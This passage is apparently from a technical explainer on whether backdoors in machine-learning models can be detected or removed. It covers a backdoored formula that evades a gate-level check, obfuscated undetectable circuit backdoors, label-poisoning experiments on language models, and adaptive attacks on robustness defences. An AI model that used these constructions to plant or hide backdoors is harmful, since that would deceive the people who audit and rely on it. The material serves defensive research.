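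The argument depends on the bits being independent. Suppose instead that bits 1 and 2 differ in only one return in a million. Then a tree that outputs bit 1 and a tree that outputs bit 2 disagree only on those returns, although both always reach a leaf at depth 1.

### Thomas Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the received function computes its answer on x', as the depth check does. An obvious analogue for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT gates, is to check the values entering each gate. The defender rejects if any gate receives a combination that is very rare on random inputs.

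Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check. With four bits, the original formula is x₄ ∧ x₃, where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR, and the backdoored formula is

(((x₁ ∨ (x₄ ∧ x₂)) ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₄ ∧ x₃)) ∧ x₃.

This expands to (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₄ ∧ x₃), so the two formulas disagree only on the input 1110, where the original outputs 0 and the backdoored one outputs 1.

The same pattern works for any number of bits n, and the only trigger is n - 1 ones followed by a zero. The backdoor is easy to spot in the multiplied-out version because one part of the formula outputs 1 only when the first n - 1 bits are all 1. For n = 30, this happens on about one random input in 500 million.

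In the nested version, every gate receives every possible combination of input values with probability at least 1/8. When the last bit is 1, which is half the time, the terms containing it keep adding new 1s to the chain, so a 1 at any stage is common. When the last bit is 0, a 1 reaches the end of the chain only if all the earlier bits are 1. The rare event is a combination of many gates' values, each of which is common on its own.

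Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before checking it. The example shows that a gate-by-gate check isn't enough, but not that formulas are indefensible.

### Circuits that hide the change

Under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist, no polynomial-time check works for general Boolean circuits of polynomial size. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine which of them a rewritten version came from.

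Under these assumptions, the class is not efficiently defendable, even when the attacker may change only one input out of 2ⁿ. For any polynomial q, no polynomial-time defender can guarantee a win rate of 1/2 + 1/q(n) once n is large. Since 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, requiring ε to be below a smaller inverse polynomial doesn't help the defender.

The proof compares three circuits under a uniform D.

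- The original is an obfuscated pseudorandom function.
- An intermediate circuit behaves identically, but it stores its answer on the trigger separately. For all other inputs it uses a "punctured" key, which gives the right answers there and makes the answer on the trigger look random.
- The backdoored circuit is the same as the intermediate one, except that the stored answer is wrong.

The original and intermediate circuits compute the same function, so a defender who could tell them apart would break the obfuscator. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ in whether the stored answer is right, but the defender can't tell which is which because the punctured key makes either answer look equally likely. The trigger is a random input, so it doesn't help the defender identify the clean case. A polynomial-time defender therefore can't distinguish clean from backdoored pairs much better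 than by guessing.

The same game is easy for a defender with unlimited time. If a million bits can describe any circuit in the class, d is at most a million. For 100-bit inputs and ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the voting procedure then loses fewer than one game in 10²². The received circuit contains enough information to expose the change, but a polynomial-time defender can't extract it.

### Do the results of 2026 weaken the assumptions?

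One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, so the result on circuits is conditional. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT requires time exponential in its number of variables, n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new running time has an exponent of order n log log n/√(log n), only slightly less than n. The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions, because they only have to withstand polynomial-time attacks and this running time is far above any polynomial.

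The assumption about obfuscation is the less certain one. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, but quantum attacks break one of these, which concerns bilinear maps. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that no construction from well-founded assumptions is known to withstand quantum computers. According to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025), all current lattice-based candidates need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have already failed. The impossibility result is therefore much better supported for defenders with ordinary computers than for those with quantum computers.

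On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the assumption about bilinear maps. If they do, the 2021 construction loses its proof of security. The result on circuits would still hold if any other efficient obfuscator exists.

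CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack that solves certain problems about structured lattices in much less than exponential time. Anthropic found no better attacks on mainstream systems using ordinary computers, and its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Lattice-based one-way functions therefore remain credible.

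Christiano and colleagues also ask, in Question 7.1, whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Such circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, the class that contains Read's example. Researchers have known since the 1990s that this class is not efficiently learnable if a certain problem about cube roots is hard. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC¹ from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) constructs pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from several other standard assumptions. These functions look random even to someone who can choose the inputs, which a defender with the full description can also do.

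This is further evidence that the class is hard to learn, but the random functions show that such a class may still be easy to defend. Reusing the attack on general circuits would also require an obfuscator whose output has logarithmic depth. No published result appears to settle Question 7.1 or Conjecture 5.4.

### Restoring an answer without detecting tampering

A defender may not need to know whether the received model is backdoored. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that computes a new answer from the model's answers on other inputs, without checking the model for a backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs.

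Suppose the correct risk score is a linear function of three boxes on the tax form, 2a + 3b + 5c, calculated modulo 101. For the return (10, 20, 30), the correct score is 28, but Eve's model gives 0. The office draws a random shift, say (7, 50, 90), and queries the model on the return plus the shift and on the return plus twice the shift. If the model is right on both, it gives 36 and 44. A linear function changes by the same amount at each step, so the correct score for the original return is 2 × 36 - 44 = 28.

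Each of the two queries, taken alone, is a uniformly random return. If the model is wrong on one return in a million, the chance that either query hits an error is at most two in a million, even though Eve chose the original return. The office can repeat the procedure with new shifts and take the most common result. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes the general method for polynomials of degree k, which needs k + 1 queries and works if the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs.

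Ordinary numerical data are harder, because a shifted input may fall outside the permitted range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a straight line through the input, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the range. They extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the value at the input, repeat this many times, and take the median. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of variables n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

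This defense reduces precision. To get within a tolerance t on every input, the original model must be within t/(20n) on nearly all of them, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables and a tolerance of 1 point, that means within 0.0005 points. For polynomials of degree k, the error can grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ.

Goldwasser and colleagues can also clean an entire model when the inputs are uniformly distributed bits and the true labels are close to a suitable function. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. Each parity records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If all the non-zero weights of the true function are large, an accurate model must have substantial weights on the same parities, whatever the attacker did to it. The defender finds those parities by querying the model, then re-estimates their weights from correctly labelled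 data.

As with the depth check, defence can take less computation than learning when the defender has access to a suspect model. For example, cleaning a sufficiently accurate model of a decision tree of depth log n takes polynomial time, but the known method for learning such trees from random examples takes superpolynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learner exists even for functions that depend on only log n of the bits.

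These guarantees don't contradict the result on circuits, because they require structure that pseudorandom functions lack. Knowing a pseudorandom function's answers on other inputs doesn't help to compute the missing answer. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would make this kind of defence possible.

### Backdoors installed through training labels

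In the attack on circuits, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. Kaneko studies an attacker who acts only through training labels and can't use this kind of computational barrier to hide a backdoor. The trained model misbehaves when an input meets the attacker's secret condition, so running it on an input tests whether the input meets that condition. Training the model and then running it is therefore a learning algorithm for the condition.

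If training takes polynomial time and the backdoor works reliably on new inputs, the condition that triggers it is efficiently learnable. So an attacker can't use such training to install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key can affect the model's weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy condition, the backdoor should activate when the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard condition, it should activate when a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, is at least 512 modulo 1,024. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to recognise the condition from the same number of labelled examples.

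| Condition | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 90–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 82–87% | 48–51% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With the weighted sum, the models memorised many of the training examples but didn't learn a rule that worked on new ones. At this size, the problem is hard for the usual gradient-based training, but not hard enough to be cryptographically secure.

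Kaneko also tested three published attacks. The attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 86 and 84 per cent when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79 and 80 per cent when it was a writing style, and 90 and 88 per cent when it was a statistical pattern of words.

The defender in these experiments has a large advantage over the defender in the game because it starts with many examples correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The argument also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, manipulate the randomness of training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

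The labelled examples can be hard to obtain. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when an input contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. Kaneko used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model misbehaved on it. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

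## Comparing defendability with tests on perturbed inputs

Researchers usually call a classifier robust if small changes to its input leave its answer unchanged. The adversary here changes only the input. For example, a taxpayer with no connection to Eve might adjust a few figures on a suspicious return until the office's model clears it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Christiano and colleagues compare adversarial examples to backdoor triggers, but the attacker they study looks for a classifier with similar outputs rather than a similar input.

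### Accuracy under attack

Perturbation robustness is a property of one fixed model. The model has it at an input x if its answer there is right and stays the same on every input within a chosen radius r of x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, measure a model f by its robust accuracy,

P[f(x) = y, and f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r of x],

where x is a random input and y is its true label. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Papers on the subject usually write ε for the radius, but it has nothing to do with the ε of the game, which measures distance between classifiers.

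For images, the distance is usually either the largest change to any single colour value (ℓ∞) or the straight-line distance over all the values (ℓ2). A standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This means the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

To run the test, researchers take each image that the model classifies correctly and use an attack program to search for a permitted change that makes the model wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images on which the model is right and the search fails. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack so that results for different models are comparable.

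The model is certainly not robust at an image if the search succeeds, but some other change may still work if it fails. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ combinations, and an attack tries very few of them. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy.

Cryptography can make this limit almost useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe an undetectable backdoor that an attacker can activate on any input by perturbing it suitably. A tester who can only query the backdoored model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original model.

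### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists 73.71 per cent as the best known accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network that achieved it, published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. It therefore classifies about one image in five correctly when unaltered but incorrectly under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this network first. An undefended network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.78 per cent of images correctly when they are unaltered and 0.0 per cent under attack.

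The leading models rely on adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to answer correctly despite the attacks. This usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. The table's last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture.

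| Images and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

AutoAttack is the same for every model, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence it is poorly suited to attack. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers tailor to one defence, and ranks each model by the lowest score anyone has obtained. The model MeanSparse would rank first on its AutoAttack score of 75.28 per cent, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust, but stronger attacks lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. Another model, which uses a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28 to 64.20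 per cent.

The drop can be much larger. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a recent defence that scored 58.61 per cent under AutoAttack on the same benchmark. Their adaptive attack reduced the score to 29.52 per cent.

Such results have a long history. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks defeated ten out of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in one early study, seven of nine defences from a leading conference in 2018, and all thirteen defences in a later study. Adapting an attack used to take an expert's time, but *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported that language-model agents could break 13 to 21 per cent of real defences on their own. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do today.

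### Certified radii

A certified radius comes with a proof that no change to the input smaller than that radius alters the model's answer. One way to obtain one is to build a network whose scores change only slowly as the input moves. Suppose moving the input by a distance t moves the list of scores by at most Lt in ℓ2 distance. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2 × Lt. If the winning score leads by m, no other score can overtake it within a distance of m/(√2 L). With L = 1 and top two scores of 3.1 and 1.7, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The calculation needs only one run of the model.

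For networks without such a built-in limit, a verification program has to search for a proof. A complete verifier either proves that the answer is stable or finds a change that alters it. This problem is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete verification as an increasingly serious bottleneck. One of its benchmarks includes problems that a state-of-the-art verifier had failed to solve in the time available.

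Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy and is far below the best accuracy measured under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The highest certified accuracy is 40.39 per cent, from a specialised architecture called SortNet, and the highest for a ReLU network is 35.84 per cent. Both models classify fewer than 55 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

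The upper and lower limits on robust accuracy can be very close. The ReLU network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84 per cent, the lower limit, and 36.69 per cent, the share of images on which it withstood AutoAttack. Melis and colleagues trained it with the help of another network, which withstood AutoAttack on 41.99 per cent of images. That second network may well be more robust, but the verifier could not show this, because it proved nothing about any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second time limit.

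Randomized smoothing works with any model. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote among the model's answers. The certificate holds only with high probability and, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. The defender in the game also takes a majority vote, but among newly trained predictors that all receive the same input.

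A certified radius shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give the example of a classifier that always answers "dog". If 95 per cent of the images show dogs, its accuracy stays at 95 per cent however far an attacker moves the input.

### What the adversary may change

Both settings start with an ordinary input drawn at random, and the adversary then makes the most harmful change the rules allow. Robust accuracy takes the worst case over nearby inputs x′ and averages it over x, while the defender's score in the game takes the worst case over nearby classifiers f* and averages it over x*. The table lists the main differences.

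| | Perturbation robustness | Defendability |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary changes | the input | the classifier |
| Limit on the change | distance r between inputs | disagreement distance ε between classifiers |
| Input the model finally sees | chosen by the adversary near an ordinary input | drawn at random from D |
| Right answer | the true label | the original classifier's answer |
| Verdict covers | one trained model | every classifier in F |
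| Form of the result | measurement on a test set, or a proof about one model | theorem that holds for every D |

Measurement has the advantage that a tester can score a network, for example with RobustBench, without knowing which other networks its developer might have produced. But the score applies only to that network and to the images and radius in the test. A theorem about a class F also covers classifiers that nobody has trained yet, as long as the original and its replacement both belong to F.

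A robustness test compares a model's answers with true labels, so it can't reveal that the model once gave a different answer. A certified radius compares one classifier's answers on nearby inputs. If the office's model wrongly clears a return from one of Eve's favoured people, and also clears every slightly altered version of that return, it still has a good certified radius there. An agreement certificate could expose the problem because it compares different classifiers on the same return.

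Some methods still carry over. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a defender can remove a backdoor at run time if the attacker activates it by perturbing the input and the model satisfies a certain smoothness condition. Christiano and colleagues note that this defence closely resembles randomized smoothing. Their own game does not require smoothness or use distances between inputs.

### A defendable class with fragile members

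Suppose returns have a suspicion score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally common, and each classifier in F flags scores at or above some cut-off. The office's classifier has its cut-off at 0.5 and is right about every unaltered return. If a taxpayer can shift the score by up to 0.1, every return between 0.4 and 0.6 can cross the cut-off, so accuracy under attack is 80 per cent.

Suppose instead that an attacker replaces the classifier, with ε = 0.001. The cut-off can move only between 0.499 and 0.501, so 0.2 per cent of returns have a valid alternative. A defender who accepts everything therefore wins 99.9 per cent of games, and does at least as well for any other distribution and cut-off, as with the ten grades. This makes the class defendable with confidence 99.9 per cent. Yet if scores are uniform and taxpayers can shift them by 0.1, every classifier in the class with a cut-off between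 0.1 and 0.9 changes its answer on a fifth of returns.

### Robust classifiers that no one can defend

For the opposite case, let the ordinary inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally common. Each classifier rounds its input to the nearest whole number and looks up the answer in a table of 1,000 entries, and F contains a classifier for every possible table. A perturbation of 0.1 never changes the rounded number or the answer, so a classifier with a correct table is 100 per cent accurate with or without an attack.

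At ε = 0.001, the attacker in the game can change any one entry. As with the 1,024 labellings of ten inputs, the attacker can start from a random table and reverse the entry for the trigger. The defender then wins exactly half the time, whatever it does.

If the original table was correct, the altered one is right on 999 of 1,000 numbers, and its accuracy under attack is 99.9 per cent. Every answer, including the wrong one, has the same certified radius as before. An office that chose its supplier by robustness scores would have almost no reason to prefer the original.

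### Whether the true label moves with the input

We might object to the cut-off example that if a return with a score of 0.45 is really harmless, the office makes no mistake by clearing it, even if the taxpayer lowered the score from 0.55. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Both count an error when the model's answer on the altered input differs from a true label. "Constant-in-the-ball" risk uses the true label of the original input, while "exact-in-the-ball" risk uses that of the altered input.

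The cut-off classifier has a risk of 20 per cent under the constant-in-the-ball standard but none under the exact-in-the-ball standard, because it is the true rule and is right everywhere. The constant-in-the-ball standard suits images, where a change of 8/255 is too small to turn a cat into a dog. It can give odd results elsewhere, as it does for parities. Changing any one of the bits a parity counts changes the true answer, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100 per cent, and a classifier that ignores its input has a lower risk.

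Gourdeau and colleagues mostly study the exact-in-the-ball standard. It is kinder to the cut-off classifier, but defendability doesn't imply robustness in this sense either.

### Learning against a one-bit change

Gourdeau and colleagues consider a learner who sees random n-bit inputs with correct labels and must produce a classifier with low exact-in-the-ball risk. The learner has unlimited computing time but only a polynomial number of examples. If the adversary can flip one bit of the input, the learner can succeed for every distribution only if the class is trivial, meaning that it contains at most two functions and these disagree on every input.

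Their simplest example uses "dictators", functions that output one bit of the input and ignore the rest. Suppose that under D the first two bits are always equal. The dictators on bit 1 and bit 2 then give the same label to every example, so no amount of data can show which is the true rule. But an adversary who flips bit 1 produces an input on which they disagree, and any label a classifier gives that input is wrong under one of the two rules. Any classifier's risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more.

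The same two dictators cause no difficulty in the game, because their disagreement distance is zero and the trigger also comes from D, so they never disagree on it. With 1,000 input bits, the class has VC dimension 9, so at ε = 0.00001 the voting defence wins more than 99.8 per cent of games for every D.

A stronger adversary can also defeat the learner under the uniform distribution. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 when all the bits in some chosen set are 1. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits and the true rule is one of two monotone conjunctions that each depend on 40 bits and have no bits in common. Among a million random examples, the chance that either rule labels any of them 1 is about two in a million, so the learner almost certainly sees only the label 0.

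On 56 per cent of random inputs, at least 20 of the 40 bits in the second rule are already 1. An adversary who may flip 20 bits can switch on the others and reach an input to which the second rule gives 1 and the first rule almost certainly gives 0. Any classifier the learner produces therefore has a risk of at least 28 per cent for one of the two rules.

The two conjunctions disagree on only about two random inputs in a trillion, so under disagreement distance they are almost the same function. This is reasonable for the game, because the trigger is a random input, but an adversary who perturbs inputs can search for inputs that D almost never produces. Monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable in the ordinary sense, so they are efficiently defendable.

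The impossibility does not hold under milder conditions. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a learner can tolerate about log n flipped bits for conjunctions and for the larger class of 1-decision lists, which test one bit at a time and answer at the first test that succeeds. Flipping one bit of an input must change its probability by at most a constant factor, which rules out distributions in which two bits always agree. A learner cannot tolerate substantially more than log n flips even for conjunctions, as the example with 40-bit rules illustrates.

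VC dimension settles the matter for the game but doesn't settle these questions, since every class of dictators has a small VC dimension. It is more useful under the constant-in-the-ball standard. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a proof by Montasser and colleagues (2019) that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by that standard, although the general bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

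### Whether a robust classifier exists

Even if a learner knows D perfectly, there may be no robust classifier for it to find. Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier can be robust only if the inputs of at least one category concentrate in a tiny part of the space, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. Suppose a model assigns one category to a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The points at least 0.01 from the edge make up 0.99³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.01, the model can be robust only if almost all the images in that category lie in this inner region.

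Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two categories may concentrate in the same place. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if the categories concentrate on well-separated sets. Human vision copes well with small perturbations, which suggests that natural images have a structure like this. The theorems on defendability, by contrast, hold for every D, however its inputs are arranged in space.

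### Possible in principle but hard to compute

Even when a robust classifier exists and the examples determine it, finding it may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues (2019) and Garg and colleagues (2020), both cited by Christiano and colleagues, studied this problem for adversarial examples, in cases where defence was statistically possible but computationally hard. The same is true of general circuits in the game.

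Gourdeau and colleagues give a short proof of such a gap. They turn any problem that is hard to learn on average into one that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly. A small construction shows how. It starts with a secret rule that nobody can learn efficiently from examples, repeats every bit of the input three times, and adds the rule's answer as the last bit. A classifier that copies the last bit is then right on every unaltered input, and a learner can find this classifier immediately.

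An adversary who flips the last bit makes this classifier wrong every time. A robust classifier has to compute the answer from the other bits, so the learner must learn the secret rule to find one. If the rule has a key, a learner with unlimited time can try every key, as with the random functions. If the adversary instead flips one of the other bits, the classifier can recover the original value by taking the majority of that bit's three copies.

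One-way functions are enough to provide a suitable secret rule, because a robust learner sees only examples of the rule. The result on circuits also needs an obfuscator, because the defender has the classifier's full description.

### Agreement over inputs and classifiers together

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of comparison. The learner has a clean training set whose labels come from some member of F. It receives a test input z, which an adversary may have moved from its original position x, and outputs an answer and a reliability radius. The answer is guaranteed to be the true label of x if the adversary moved the input by less than that radius. The learner may also give no guarantee.

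To compute the radius, the learner checks every classifier in F that fits the training data and every input the adversary could have turned into z. If all these classifiers give the same answer on all these inputs, that answer must be right, because the true rule is among the classifiers and x is among the inputs. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can output a larger radius.

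Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 again, the highest score among the harmless training returns is 0.48, and the lowest among the suspicious ones is 0.53. The true cut-off could be anywhere between these two scores. For a test return that scores 0.65, the nearest score on which the remaining classifiers disagree is just below 0.53, so the learner answers "suspicious" with a radius of 0.12. At 0.40 it answers "harmless" with a radius of 0.08, which is too small to protect against shifts of 0.1. At 0.50 it gives no guarantee.

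This is stricter than an ordinary certified radius, which depends only on whether a single model's answers agree with one another. A classifier that always answers "dog" therefore has an unlimited certified radius.

If the office wants the true label of z itself, the learner only needs to check that the remaining classifiers all give z the same label. The check is also easier when only people with suspicious returns have a motive to alter them. In that case, if all the remaining classifiers label z suspicious, the original return was suspicious too, and the learner doesn't need to examine the inputs around z.

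These guarantees can cover most inputs. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues consider flat boundaries through the origin, well-behaved data with variance 1 in every direction, and an adversary who moves each input by a distance of at most s. After the move, the share of inputs that still have a reliability radius of at least q is at least 1 - 2(s + q), minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With s = q = 0.05, this is 80 per cent before subtracting that term. When no classifier fits the data perfectly, a version of the learner requires agreement among all classifiers whose training error is at most a chosen level.

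The same reasoning would work for an office that trusts neither its classifier nor its input. Suppose it receives a classifier f′ within ε of the original f, and a return z within r of the original return x. If every classifier in F within ε of f′ gives the same answer on every input within r of z, then f(x) = f′(z), since f and x are both included. For a received cut-off of 0.5, uniform scores, ε = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this condition holds for the 79.8 per cent of returns that score below 0.399 or from 0.601 upwards. Nearly all of the other returns are excluded because of the possible change to the input.

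For flat boundaries, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues express the search for the nearest disagreement as an optimisation problem that general-purpose software can try to solve. They leave open how to do this efficiently for neural networks.

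## Judging whether the theory applies to a trained network

The results on the game hold for any function class F, including the functions a neural network can compute. To apply them to a particular network, the tax office has to determine what F contains, how large its VC dimension d is, how small a distance ε the office can justify, and whether the trigger is a random input.

### The function class of a network

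The natural choice of F is the set of functions the network's architecture can compute. The office can confirm that the received function is in F by loading the weights, but it has to assume that the original was a network with the same architecture.

A smaller class F makes defence easier, and the office can sometimes justify assuming one. Suppose it gets a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights from a source it trusts, and Eve supplies only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the network for tax returns. If the adapter has 10 million 16-bit weights, F contains at most 2 to the power 160 million functions, so d is at most 160 million. If Eve supplies the whole network, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 112 billion on d.

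The theory also assumes a single yes-or-no answer, while a language model writes text. ARC suggests handling this by reading the output one bit at a time, but the failure probabilities can add up. If each bit of a 1,000-bit answer has a 0.001 per cent chance of failure, the chance of a failure somewhere in the answer can be as high as 1 per cent.

### The VC dimension of a network

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W, so it can be much larger than the number of parameters.

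The construction stores answers in the binary digits of the weights. Each input corresponds to one weight and one digit position, and the network outputs the digit stored there. With 1,000 weights that hold ten digits each, a network of 53 layers and 1,322 parameters can represent any labeling of 10,000 inputs. Changing one digit changes the answer on exactly one of these inputs, which is the kind of change an attacker wants.

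Real networks store weights with finite precision, which limits how many answers each weight can hold. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that with B bits per parameter, d is at most of order WB + W log W. The second term accounts for the choice of which units to connect, so for a fixed architecture the limit is WB.

For transformers, input length also matters. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound for a simplified transformer in which each position attends only to the highest-ranked others. An input length of T adds a term of order WL log T to the bound, so squaring the length only doubles that term.

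ARC's working assumption is that d is similar to the number of parameters. For a network with 7 billion parameters, the voting defence then guarantees a 90 per cent win rate only if ε is below about one in a trillion. If d is 112 billion, ε has to be 16 times smaller.

These figures may be too pessimistic. *VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime* (2021) points out that the most successful networks have far more parameters than training examples, and classical VC theory can't explain why they work if d is at least the number of weights. ARC accepts that the theory's bounds are weak for networks, but argues that the voting defence relies on learning, so it benefits whenever learning does better than its bounds. The attack that defeats every defender also needs a distribution concentrated on a shattered set, which ordinary tax returns are unlikely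 to follow. The office may therefore do better than the theorem guarantees, but it can't calculate by how much.

### Estimating ε from samples

If n random inputs show no disagreement, ε is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which is why the office's check against 3,000 stored answers put ε below 0.001. If there is one disagreement, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

This bound is far too loose for a large network. The voting defence loses at most a fraction 15dε of games, which is 45d/n when ε is 3/n. To bring the bound down to 10 per cent, the office needs n = 450d comparisons without a disagreement, which is about 3.2 trillion inputs when d is 7 billion.

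The comparison also requires answers from the original model rather than from another honestly trained network, because even the 50 number-theory models trained on the same task disagreed with one another on about 0.8 per cent of inputs. An office that still has the original can run it on the suspicious return, so sampling helps mainly when the office kept some of the original's answers but not the model, or when the original is too slow to run on every return.

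### Whether the trigger is random

A defence that wins 99 per cent of games may still lose up to 2 per cent of the games in which the attacker made a swap. These losses could all fall on the same 2 per cent of triggers. In that case, about 20 of every 1,000 ordinary returns may defeat the defence every time, and an attacker who can choose a return instead of accepting a random one could pick one of those 20.

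Many real backdoors also use a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain, such as a patch on an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. Inputs with such a trigger have almost no probability under D, so the office can learn almost nothing about them from a high win rate in the game. An agreement certificate would still be valid on an input the attacker chose, but a class as rich as a large network's is unlikely to provide one.

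### ARC's argument that large backdoors get trained away

ARC argues that ε should be small when a backdoor arises during training without anyone planting it. Suppose such a backdoor makes the network misbehave on a fraction ε of training inputs. If ε is large compared with 1/d, and the number of training examples is at least comparable to d, the misbehaviour will show up many times. Training will penalise it each time and should eventually remove it. Any backdoor that survives should therefore have an ε that is small compared with 1/d, which is also the condition for defence to be possible.

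The argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A common rule for language models is to train on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. If d equals the number of parameters and each token is a separate example, a fault with ε = 1/d appears about 20 times during training. If a network had 100 times as many parameters but only ten times as much data, a fault with ε = 1/d would appear about twice.

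The choice of what to count as an example also matters. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,680 tokens, that is about 155 million documents, or one for every 84 parameters. At ε = 1/d, a fault that depends on the whole document would then have only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among them.

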